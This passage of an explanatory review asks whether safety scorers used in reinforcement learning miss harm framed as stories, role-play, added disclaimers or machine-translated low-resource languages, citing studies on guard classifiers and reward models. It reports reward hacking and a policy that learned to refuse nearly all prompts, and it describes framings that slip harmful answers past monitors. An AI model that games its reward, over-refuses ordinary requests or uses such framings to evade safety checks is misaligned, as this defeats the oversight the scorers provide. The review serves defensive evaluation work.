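# Do safety reward models recognize harmful answers given as fiction, role-play, code or another language?

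## How does a safety scorer turn an answer into a reward?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests while still answering ordinary ones. Much of it runs without a person reading each answer. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts. A second model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A safety scorer is any model whose output is used to rate how safe an answer is. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT, in which developers fine-tune a text-completing model on questions and answers, train a scorer on human preferences, and then use that scorer to drive reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the policy gets no information about harm except the score.

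The same harmful content can reach the scorer in many forms, or framings. A fictional framing puts it in the events or dialogue of a story, and a hypothetical framing presents it as a thought experiment. In a persona framing, or role-play, the policy speaks as a character. An encoded framing puts the text into a cipher or computer code, so it no longer appears as ordinary words. The answer can also be in another language, sometimes a low-resource one, meaning a language with little text available for training models. For weapons, drugs or hacking, an answer in any framing is harmful if it contains operational detail, meaning content specific enough to help someone carry out a harmful act, so a novel about a poisoner is harmless by this test unless it contains a usable method.

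### Three kinds of scorer

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Its training data are usually pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label on the one that a person or another model preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of comparisons, turns two scores into a probability. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, then

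P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeled preference. When the preferred answer leads by 2 points, its probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. When it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, so badly ranked pairs influence the model most. Lambert points out that only the difference between scores matters. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a raw score of 3 has no fixed meaning such as "safe".

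*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a safety scorer of this kind, built on Meta's Llama 3 8B with answer pairs that experts had annotated for safety violations. Some reward models are designed differently. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs. Its safety reward model is closer to a classifier, because DeepSeek-AI trained it on 106,000 prompts with single answers marked safe or unsafe.

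Guard classifiers are models trained to label a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe, often with a probability. Developers built them mainly to filter the prompts and answers of deployed chatbots. Many are language models that read the conversation and generate a verdict. The probability such a guard gives to "unsafe" is the unsafe probability, p. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced a guard trained on 87,000 examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one trained on over 1.19 million, with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. An operator can count that label as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). What a guard flags depends partly on the mix of safe and unsafe examples in its training data. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples, its guard began to pass borderline cases that it had previously flagged.

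An LLM judge is a general language model with grading instructions in its prompt, so it needs no safety training of its own, and its operator can change the standard by rewriting the instructions. The verdict may be a word or a grade. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) uses one judge to rate how far an answer refuses, from 0 to 10, and another to decide, sentence by sentence, whether a model's written reasoning recognizes a harmful request and acts on it. The second judge agreed with human evaluation 95 percent of the time, which is a good result on one narrow task but little evidence of how well judges perform in general.

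### From score to reward

The simplest way to turn a guard classifier's output into a reward is to subtract the unsafe probability from one. An answer with an unsafe probability of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, and an answer with a probability of 0.05 gets 0.95. Because the reward is continuous, the policy can increase its reward by moving an answer from clearly unsafe to borderline.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) applies a variant of this with an off-the-shelf scorer. Its training recipe, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), sends answers to harmful prompts to OpenAI's Moderation API, which returns a harmfulness score between 0 and 1 for each of several topics, such as hate or violence. If the highest topic score is below 0.1, the reward is 1. Otherwise the reward is one minus that score, so an answer with a highest score of 0.85 earns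 0.15. The allowance below 0.1 leaves the policy some room to explore. The safety score depends on the answer alone, so the harm has to be recognizable without the request.

TARS also trains on harmless prompts and scores those answers with a different model, a general preference reward model, using a sigmoid function to map its output to a value between 0 and 1. It does this because, in early runs on harmful prompts only, the reward quickly reached its maximum, answers got shorter, and the policy began refusing harmless prompts too.

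Zhou and colleagues built SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment) around Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, a guard classifier from IBM. The policy here is a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate reasoning before its final answer, and the guard scores the two parts separately. For harmful prompts the reward is

R = ½ × (reasoning safety × early recognition) + ½ × answer safety

The two safety terms are the guard's probabilities, with higher values for safer text. The early-recognition term comes from the sentence-level judge. It is 1 if the first sentence of the reasoning recognizes the harm, falls as recognition comes later, and is 0 if it never comes. If the guard gives the reasoning 0.9 and the answer 0.95, and recognition comes in the third of ten sentences, the early-recognition term is 0.8 because two of the ten sentences precede recognition. The reward is then 0.36 + 0.475, or about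 0.84. The reward includes this term because the guard alone was too lenient. Even in plain text, it could give a score of about 0.3 to reasoning that headed toward compliance without spelling out harmful instructions.

A cruder conversion applies a threshold and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The Qwen Team tried this on its 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, giving a 1 only if Qwen3Guard labeled both the reasoning and the answer safe. With reasoning mode off, the share of safe answers rose from 64.7 to 100 percent, as measured by WildGuard, which was not used in the reward. Refusals also rose, from 12.9 to 96.6 percent, because the reward measured only safety and the model learned to satisfy it by refusing nearly everything.

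The team's second reward therefore used a helpfulness score and capped it at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe answers. Refusals fell to 5.3 percent, while WildGuard still rated 98.1 percent of answers safe. An LLM judge rated 86.5 percent safe. Because the two scorers differed this much on the same policy, a safety rate is hard to interpret without knowing which scorer produced it.

OpenAI took a different route to the same balance in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a training method, used for GPT-5, that multiplies two scores:

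r = h · s

The safety score s runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1, and is high if the answer does what the user asked or declines with clear reasons and useful alternatives. Both scorers receive the prompt and the final answer, but not the reasoning. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a fully helpful answer with s = 0 gets 0, a curt refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.2 gets 0.2, and a general overview with s = 1 and h = 0.7 gets 0.7. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) also multiplies a safety reward by a helpfulness reward. A harmful answer that the safety scorer misses keeps its full helpfulness score, so it can get a higher reward than a refusal.

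### How the reward changes the policy

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the training method behind TARS and, in a variant called DAPO, behind SARA. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, eight in TARS and sixteen in *DeepSeek-R1*, and the scorer gives each a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

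Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two gets −1.73. A limit on the size of each update, and usually a penalty for drifting far from a reference model, keep training stable.

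Because the advantage is relative, a group of answers with identical rewards provides no training signal. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for 0/1 safety rewards. If the policy answers a prompt safely with probability p, a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.02 and G = 8, that is about 15 percent. The other 85 percent of groups provide no signal, although training is most needed on such prompts. In the paper's preliminary runs, half of the eight-answer groups were entirely unsafe. The analysis assumes that the scorer's verdicts are correct. If a scorer wrongly passes eight harmful answers in a group of eight, their advantages are all zero, just as they would be for eight safe answers.

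Developers know that the scorer is a weak point. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, and in the second stage of reinforcement learning it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. It found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward through the scorer's errors instead of by doing what the scorer was meant to measure.

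### Harmful request, refusal, harmful answer

A safety pipeline can include separate judgments of whether the request is harmful, whether the answer refuses, and whether the answer is harmful. Both *WildGuard* and Qwen3Guard report all three. These judgments enter the reward at different points. TARS and SARA use the harmfulness of the request to choose the scorer, and the second Qwen reward has a separate penalty for refusals. In all of these pipelines, the safety score itself is meant to apply to what the policy wrote.

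Whether a request is harmful doesn't determine whether the answer is harmful or a refusal. A user who states a violent aim may get a safe answer that doesn't refuse, such as a general account of why such acts fail. A harmless request may be refused, which is over-refusal if the model refuses only because the request resembles a harmful one. An innocent-looking request may get an answer with operational detail. Yuan and colleagues give an example of two prompts that ask for the same pyrotechnic information. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had refusal-based training, refused the prompt with the more suspicious wording and answered the other in full. The researchers attribute the difference to training that centered on the intent implied in the prompt, and their own method judges the output instead.

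This distinction matters more when a request uses a framing such as fiction, because a harmless-looking request can produce a harmful story, and a request that mentions a crime can produce an ordinary thriller. A scorer that relies on the request, or on whether the answer sounds like a refusal, will miss some harmful answers and penalize some harmless ones.

### Counting a scorer's errors

Take an invented set of 100 answers, 20 of them harmful and 80 harmless. Ten are stories and the rest are plain English. A guard classifier labels all of them, with these results:

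| Form | Harmful answers | Of these, missed | Harmless answers | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 15 | 0 | 75 | 2 |
| Story | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 4 | 80 | 2 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful answers that the scorer labels safe, here 4 of 20, or 20 percent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful, here 2 of 80, or 2.5 percent. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 94 percent. This figure makes the scorer look better than it is because most of the answers are harmless, so a program that labeled every answer safe would be 80 percent accurate.

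F1 is a stricter summary because it ignores the harmless answers that the scorer correctly passed. It combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful (16 of 18), with recall, the share of harmful answers that the scorer flagged (16 of 20). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.84 here. F1 depends on the threshold and on how harm is defined in the benchmark. For example, the largest Qwen3Guard model gets 70.5 in strict mode and 64.2 in loose mode on one set of answers, but does slightly better in loose mode on another set.

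Reward models need a different measure because their scores have no natural cutoff. Each of the 20 harmful answers is paired with a harmless answer to the same prompt, and pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the harmless answer scores higher. If a reward model gets 17 of the 20 pairs right, its accuracy is 85 percent, while random guessing would average 50 percent. If all three errors are among the five stories, its accuracy on stories is 40 percent.

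The guard in the table has the same problem. Its FNR is 0 percent in plain English and 80 percent in stories, but this detection gap of 80 percentage points isn't visible in its 94 percent accuracy or its F1 of 0.84. That F1 is ordinary for a good guard. The Qwen Team reports an average of 83.9 for its largest model on English answers, choosing the better mode for each benchmark. If only one of the hundred answers were a harmful story, missing it would lower accuracy by just one percentage point. Splitting the results by form reveals the gap, but only if each form has enough harmful answers. Four misses out of five are statistically compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent.

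## Do scorers miss harm told as a story or spoken by a character?

Counting the harmful stories a scorer misses requires first deciding which stories are harmful. For weapons, drugs and hacking, the usual test is whether the answer contains operational detail, but many real answers are harder to classify, and existing grading rules don't settle all of them.

### Which stories count as harmful?

A harmful method works just as well when a fictional character explains it, and anyone who wants it can copy the passage and ignore the plot. That is one reason to judge an answer only by the information it gives. Another is that if a fictional setting lowered the harm score, a user could get a lower score for any request by adding a sentence about a novel.

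Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) follow this reasoning in *REINS* when they grade answers to GUISE, a benchmark of 900 harmful prompts in plausible disguises. They built it to test a method for steering models toward refusal. In 36.8 percent of the prompts, the disguise is some kind of fiction, such as a novel, game or invented world. They instruct their LLM judge to treat the prompt as background and look for harm in the text of the answer. The judge should count an answer as harmful only if it contains substance that advances the request, such as usable instructions, concrete dangerous advice or hateful claims, and should count borderline answers as safe. The human annotators who settle disputes between judges have an additional rule that a purely fictional answer is safe but one with operational detail is harmful.

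*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar criteria for training a generative reward model, which writes a short critique of two answers before choosing one. Under these criteria, the model should judge an answer by what it gives the user, whatever its tone or disclaimers. If an answer opens like a refusal but then supplies harmful methods, the added detail counts against it. Refusing a harmless request framed as fiction or a game also counts as a failure. A teacher model receives the criteria during training, but the finished reward model has to apply them without being given them. The benchmarks in *RM-OPD* group all safety questions together, so they don't show how well the reward model has learned the part about fiction.

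The case for giving weight to the setting is that villains, violence and crime are common in fiction, so a scorer that reacts to menacing language will penalize a lot of harmless writing. In one example from *RM-OPD*, a user asks for the best way to destroy an opponent at chess. A reward model that Su and colleagues had trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on mixed tasks preferred a refusal to brief, sound chess advice, because it classified the question as having a negative intent. Such a model could easily make the same mistake with a thriller.

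For weapons, drugs and hacking, the two positions are mostly compatible. A murder scene without a usable method is harmless on either view, while a scene with a usable method is harmful on the first view and hard to defend on the second. GUISE pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one. One pair that illustrates this distinction is set in a science-fiction colony where a person can choose to die. The harmless prompt asks for a character's reasons and state of mind and explicitly excludes technical detail, while the harmful one asks for a method, presented as part of a game's lore.

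The conflict is real when the harm lies in what a text expresses, as with hate speech, harassment or the glorification of violence. Such a text may contain no harmful instructions for a scorer to find, and its setting changes what it communicates. A bigot's speech in a novel, for example, can condemn bigotry even though the same paragraph would be bigotry on its own.

*REINS* includes a case of this kind on which two LLM judges disagreed. The prompt asked for a profile of an alien species that it described as a direct stand-in for a real ethnic group. The answer portrayed the aliens as expendable and without individuality but never mentioned the real group. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labeled the answer harmful because it dehumanized a group in line with existing stereotypes. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled it safe because it described a fictional species and made no claim about real people.

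The rules give some support to both verdicts. Hateful claims count as harm, and the prompt makes the target clear. But the judge is also supposed not to infer content that isn't in the answer, and the annotators' rule passes pure fiction without operational detail. Hate speech rarely contains such detail, so a fiction rule that works well for weapons would pass almost any hateful allegory. A benchmark that covers both kinds of harm probably needs a separate rule for each.

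Such disputes were rare while Ding and colleagues were building GUISE, but they checked for them only when GPT-4o-mini called an answer harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed those answers and disagreed on 26. Human annotators found that GPT-4o-mini had been wrong in nine of those cases, all of them false alarms. When GPT-4o-mini called an answer safe, the researchers revised the prompt instead of asking for a second opinion, so they have no count of the harmful answers that GPT-4o-mini missed.

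On GUISE, too, the measured harm rate depends heavily on the judge. Across nine models' answers, GPT-4o-mini rated an average of 72.9 percent harmful, Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 46.3 percent. On AdvBench, an older benchmark of undisguised requests, the same judges' figures were 39.5, 29.3 and 26.8 percent. The gap between the strictest and most lenient judges is about twice as wide on GUISE in percentage points but similar in proportion, because the most lenient judge finds roughly two-thirds as much harm as the strictest on both benchmarks. The figures are therefore little evidence that disguises make judges disagree more. The comparison has no human labels, so it can't show which judge is most accurate.

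### Rewriting harmful answers as stories

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether story form alone changes a scorer's verdict, and they collected human labels for the stories. They randomly sampled 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from the 300 in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of attacks on chatbots' safety training. Three annotators had labeled each answer by majority vote. A language model, Mistral Nemo, rewrote each sampled answer as a bulleted list, a formal news item and a literary story, with instructions to keep the meaning, keywords and information.

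The researchers then had people label the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for every list and story and for 99 percent of the news items. So by human judgment, the rewriting barely changed how harmful the answers were.

*Know Thy Judge* calls the four scorers judges, but all of them are guard classifiers in the sense used here. They are the classifier developed for the HarmBench benchmark, Google's ShieldGemma 9B, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, and WildGuard. With 50 answers in each class, one answer is worth 0.02 in any error rate, so the results are easier to assess as counts:

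| Guard classifier | Missed, original | Missed, list | Missed, news | Missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

With answers in story form, the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate (FNR) rose from 0.12 to 0.36, ShieldGemma's from 0.50 to 0.70, and WildGuard's from 0.02 to 0.12. The paper's text gives WildGuard's increase as 0.12, but its table correctly gives 0.10. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer harmful answers in story form than in the original form (one instead of two), but flagged more harmless ones (nine instead of six).

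Each guard classified the same 50 harmful answers in both forms, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many verdicts changed and in which direction. If story form made no difference, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way. The paper reports only totals, but these limit how many verdicts could have changed in each direction.

The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more answers when they were told as stories. The weakest case for a real effect is that the story form produced 18 new misses while the classifier caught all six answers it had missed before. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2 percent of the time. That makes the increase hard to dismiss, but the researchers made twelve such comparisons (four guards and three styles), and one or two results with low probabilities are less surprising among twelve comparisons than one would be in a single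 comparison.

ShieldGemma had ten more misses. If every changed verdict went from harmful to safe, the probability of such a result by chance would be 0.2 percent. If six or more verdicts also changed from safe to harmful, it would be above 5 percent. WildGuard had five more misses, and the probability of that by chance is at least 6 percent, even if every changed verdict went from harmful to safe. Llama Guard 3 had one fewer miss and three more false alarms, which are changes too small to show that it became stricter.

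The miss rates themselves are also very uncertain. Six misses in 50 are compatible with a true miss rate on stories of about 5 to 24 percent, and Llama Guard 3's single miss is compatible with a rate of up to about 11 percent. The dataset contained 110 harmful answers, so a larger test was possible. If WildGuard's error rates had held across all 110, it would have had about 11 additional misses, and chance would have been an unlikely explanation.

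The three guards that missed more harmful stories also flagged fewer harmless ones, so narrative prose made them more lenient in general. The HarmBench classifier's misses doubled from 6 to 12 when the answers became news items, so its errors aren't specific to fiction. Lists had little effect on any of the four scorers. For the HarmBench classifier, at least, some of the difficulty seems to come from continuous prose, with literary language adding to it.

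The measured gap may be too small, because Mistral Nemo had to keep the original's keywords, which gives a guard more to recognize than a story that never names its subject would. But Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that some of the guards may have trained on this dataset or similar material. That training could lower error rates more on the original answers than on the stories, and so exaggerate the gap.

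Some of the misses may also reflect a stricter standard for calling fiction harmful, rather than a failure to detect instructions. The paper gives one harmful answer both as an overview of ways to infiltrate a government agency and as a gothic passage about shadowy figures. The methods in the passage are general enough that a newspaper article might mention them. Human annotators called it harmful, but it could reasonably count as safe under the *REINS* rules, which require harmful substance and treat borderline cases as safe. A test in which every harmful story contained clear operational detail would separate the two explanations.

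### Adding text around a harmful answer

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a larger test with newer scorers and found that most were stable. They added short fixed texts before or after 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench, without changing the answers. Six of these texts, including a disclaimer and a reflection on ethics, made harmful answers sound safer, and three others made refusals sound more dangerous.

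The eight scorers were a keyword filter, two guard classifiers and four LLM judges, one of which counts twice because it was tested with two sets of grading instructions. The main measure is the flip rate, the share of answers a scorer originally classified correctly for which the added text changed the verdict. To allow for random variation, Zhou and colleagues also measured how often a scorer changed its verdict when given identical text several times.

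The largest effects came from two of the additions to harmful answers. One was a preface that presented the material as part of an authorized university course. The other was a brief refusal followed by the claim that the rest was hypothetical. The percentages for the seven scorers based on language models were:

| Scorer | Flip rate, course preface | Flip rate, refusal and hypothetical | Variation on identical text |
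|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 1.0 | 19.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

GPT-4o-mini changed 58 of 291 correct verdicts when the refusal and hypothetical opening was added. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduced the rate only to 18.2 percent, so most of these errors were systematic. Llama Guard 4 changed 34 of 277 verdicts with the course preface, and nearly all of those errors recurred on every repetition. The flip rates of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI guard, never exceeded its normal variation. DeepSeek-Chat's verdicts varied so much on identical text that its results are weak evidence of the additions' effect.

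The two rows for GPT-4o-mini show the same model with different instructions. The general instructions already told it to grade content instead of tone, and to call an answer unsafe if it began with a refusal and then gave operational detail. Shorter instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific, actionable harm reduced the flip rate from 19.9 to 1.7 percent. So at least part of the weakness came from how the judge applied its standard, not from an inability to recognize the harmful text.

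Some additions made scorers stricter. Adding a closing warning that the information was dangerous led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 harmful answers it had previously missed, with no new misses. Adding a disclaimer similarly led Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch ten more.

These results are consistent with *Know Thy Judge*, because adding text to an answer and rewriting it test different abilities. Added text leaves every harmful sentence in place, so a scorer that flags any harmful passage will still get the answer right, though one that judges the answer by its opening or as a whole may not. Rewriting the answer as a story puts the same information in new wording, spread through a plot and mixed with description, so a scorer can miss it even when checking every line.

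When a test leaves the answer as it was, a changed verdict is almost certainly an error, and no one needs to check that the answer is still harmful. Rewriting the answer may remove some of its detail, so the results of tests that do this are only as reliable as the human labels.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras and colleagues also tested their four guards on harmful answers with refusal-like text added before and after, and the guards ranked completely differently than they had on stories. WildGuard, which missed only 6 of 50 harmful stories, missed all 50 answers with the added text. The HarmBench classifier, which missed 18 of the stories, missed only 6 answers with the added text, the same number as in their original form. A scorer's stability on one test is therefore poor evidence of its stability on the other, so the good results in *Style Over Substance* don't show whether newer scorers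 recognize harmful stories. The two papers have no scorer in common, although each tests a version of Llama Guard.

Newer scorers may also be weak on prose. After the refusal and hypothetical opening, GPT-4o-mini erred most often on disinformation (46 percent) and sexual content (44 percent), and made no errors on malware and hacking (0 of 17). After the course preface, Llama Guard 4 erred most often on privacy violations and disinformation, and also made no errors on malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends in better with harmful prose than with code. The groups are small, but the pattern is consistent with the higher miss rates for news and stories in *Know Thy Judge*.

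### Hypotheticals and characters

Adding text to an answer is a fairly realistic way to test hypothetical framing. Many hypothetical answers open by calling the subject a thought experiment and then continue in plain language, much like the altered answers in *Style Over Substance*. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hypothetical claim, because the added text also contains a refusal. As Zhou and colleagues point out, GPT-4o-mini may have reacted to either part or to the combination. Testing the refusal and the hypothetical opening separately would resolve this.

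Neither *Know Thy Judge* nor *Style Over Substance* gives a separate miss rate for role-play answers. The stories in *Know Thy Judge* are written in a general literary style, with a narrator and occasional dialogue. A role-play answer may consist entirely of one character speaking to the user, and it can be direct and instructive, without the scene-setting that might distract a scorer. Applying the story figures to role-play would therefore be a guess, and the true miss rate could be higher or lower.

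*Style Over Substance* contains some indirect evidence. The original labels for its 600 answers came from JailbreakBench's classifier, so one of the researchers checked a sample of 145, including 100 cases in which added text had changed a scorer's verdict. In 90 of the 100, the human label confirmed the scorer's error. The classifier had labeled the other ten as refusals, but they were role-play answers that resembled refusals and contained actionable harmful content.

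These ten cases show that an automatic labeler can mistake harmful role-play for a refusal, but not how often this happens, because the sample was selected for changed verdicts and JailbreakBench answers come from deliberate attacks. A second annotator, who did not know the hypothesis, relabeled only 40 of the 145 items. If a benchmark takes its labels from a classifier that misses harmful role-play, it will count another scorer that makes the same mistake as correct and treat a correct flag as a false alarm.

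### Reward models

For a reward model, the corresponding error is scoring a harmful answer above a harmless one. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested how easily changes of form disturb such rankings. They applied 28 transformations, from typing errors to paraphrases, to answer pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Each was meant to preserve the meaning or at least the correct ranking. They tested ten leading reward models, seven that output a score and three that write a verdict.

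The transformation designed for safety places the user's question inside a well-known jailbreak prompt, such as one that gives the model a persona with different rules. The two answers stay the same, so a refusal that ranked above a harmful answer should still rank above it. This tests role-play in the request, not in the answer. It still matters for training, because a persona in the prompt could change the score of a harmful answer written in plain English.

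Wu and colleagues trained a reward model by a standard method, and its pairwise accuracy on safety questions fell from 84.6 percent on the original pairs to 75.3 percent on the transformed ones. The second figure combines all the transformations that apply to safety questions, so it isn't an estimate of the effect of fiction or role-play. The model's training data contained no explicit safety examples, and a reward model trained for safety might be more robust.

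Of the 28 transformations in *reWordBench*, paraphrasing is closest to the story test because it rewords the answers themselves. On safety questions, it lowered the reward model's accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the other transformations. In the other three subject areas (ordinary chat, difficult chat and reasoning), it lowered accuracy less than the other transformations did. This might mean that the reward model's safety judgments depend unusually heavily on familiar wording. But Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases, with only small-scale manual checks, and its safety training may have led it to soften some of the harmful answers, which would make the correct ranking less clear. None of the transformations turns an answer into a story or a character's speech, so *reWordBench* doesn't measure how reward models rank harmful fiction against a refusal.

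## Do scorers miss harm written in other languages?

A good translation changes an answer's wording but keeps its information, so it tests the effect of form more cleanly than rewriting the answer as a story does. Researchers have tested scorers on far more translated answers than the 50 harmful stories in *Know Thy Judge*, but they relied mostly on machine translation, which may not preserve all the information.

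### Reward models in well-resourced languages

RewardBench, the source of the answer pairs in *reWordBench*, is in English. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated it into 23 languages with Google Translate to make *M-REWARDBENCH*, then removed prompts with several translation errors or ideas specific to English. The safety part has 736 pairs in each language. In most, the better answer is a refusal, but RewardBench also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the scorer should prefer the helpful answer. A fall in accuracy can therefore mean that the scorer misses more harm, prefers more refusals of harmless requests, or both.

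The researchers tested 25 scorers, including reward models and LLM judges, and published safety results for the ten with the best overall scores. Nine of the ten were less accurate on the translated safety pairs than on the English pairs. The paper reports an average drop of 5.96 percentage points, but the ten figures it lists average 5.7, or about 42 more wrongly ranked pairs per language. BTRM Qwen 2 7B, a reward model that outputs a score, lost 11.74 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse 32B, both used as judges, lost 3.22 points each. The exception was Llama 3 70B, which gained 2.90 points.

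Across all subjects, LLM judges lost about 3 percent on average and the other scorers more than 8 percent. There was a similar gap on safety, where the seven judges in the top ten lost an average of 4.4 points and the other three scorers lost 8.9. But three is a small group, and a scorer's type is a poor guide to how it will do on safety. URM Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three, lost only 3.39 points, while the judges Command R+ and Llama 3.1 70B lost 9.60 and 8.51.

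These averages can also hide large differences between languages. Gureja and colleagues report accuracy by language only for all subjects together. On that measure, GPT-4 Turbo stays between 81.9 percent (Persian) and 85.2 percent (French), but BTRM Qwen 2 7B gets 75.5 percent in Portuguese and 60.5 percent in Greek, which is much closer to guessing.

The scorers date from 2024, so the sizes of these losses are out of date. The choice of languages is a more lasting limitation, because most are European or major Asian languages with plenty of text online. The published results include no Swahili, Bengali or Basque.

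### Basque, Galician and Swahili

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) included three low-resource languages among the ten in their *MM-EVAL* safety test. They count a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1 percent of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, medium-resource if it makes up more than 0.1 percent, and low-resource if it makes up less.

The test has 914 pairs, about 90 in each language. The harmful answers come from the test set of *WildGuard*, and Google Translate supplied the versions in other languages. The safe answers are new. GPT-4o-mini wrote them under an instruction to refuse and explain why, and OpenAI's Moderation API filtered the results. Four of the twelve scorers show the range of pairwise accuracy, in percent:

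| Language | Resources | Skywork-Reward 8B | URM 8B | GPT-4 | Tülu 2.5 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 91.3 | 78.3 | 51.6 | 15.2 |
| Italian | High | 90.0 | 76.7 | 47.8 | 14.4 |
| Vietnamese | High | 88.9 | 73.3 | 45.6 | 62.2 |
| Japanese | High | 82.4 | 65.9 | 38.5 | 35.2 |
| Korean | Medium | 87.1 | 61.3 | 38.7 | 62.4 |
| Arabic | Medium | 82.6 | 66.3 | 40.2 | 66.3 |
| Thai | Medium | 78.0 | 58.2 | 39.6 | 80.2 |
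| Galician | Low | 86.5 | 77.5 | 52.8 | 9.0 |
| Swahili | Low | 65.6 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 28.0 |
| Basque | Low | 64.5 | 43.0 | 33.3 | 31.2 |

The clearest evidence of a language gap comes from Skywork-Reward, an open reward model that had the best safety score of the twelve. It misranked 8 of 92 pairs in English and 33 of 93 in Basque. These counts are consistent with true error rates of about 4 to 16 percent in English and 26 to 46 percent in Basque, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. URM shows a similar pattern, but its developers built it by training Skywork-Reward further, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

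Galician is an exception. Skywork-Reward did better in Galician than in Japanese, even though Galician is low-resource by the Common Crawl measure. This is probably because Galician closely resembles Portuguese and Spanish, so a scorer can use what it learned from them. Basque has no close relatives that could help in this way. If so, the combined amount of text in a language and its relatives matters more than the amount in the language alone.

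Most of the other scorers also did badly in English, so it is hard to use their results to measure the effect of language. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the harmful answer in 93 percent of the English pairs. Son and colleagues suspect that the adversarial prompts in *WildGuard* caused this. Another possibility is that these scorers favor any answer that does what the user asked, whether or not they detect the harm. Neither explanation involves language. The paper's average loss of 18.4 percent from English to low-resource languages includes such scorers, so Skywork-Reward's figures are better evidence.

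The Tülu column suggests that something besides harm affects the rankings. This reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 85 percent of English pairs but scored the refusal higher in 80 percent of Thai pairs, and it is unlikely to recognize harm better in Thai. The way the answers were produced could explain the difference. Outside English, the harmful answers were machine-translated, while GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals directly in each language. Son and colleagues checked the pairs and found that the refusals were more fluent.

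They argue that the labels remain correct, since the safe answer is then both safer and more fluent. That is true, but it weakens the test as a measure of whether a scorer recognizes harm, because a scorer that prefers fluent text will get many pairs right. The safe answers have this advantage only outside English, where the harmful answers were translated, so the test probably overstates accuracy in the other nine languages and understates how far it falls below accuracy in English. Skywork-Reward's 64.5 percent in Basque may include pairs it got right because the safe answer was more fluent.

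### Guard classifiers judging answers

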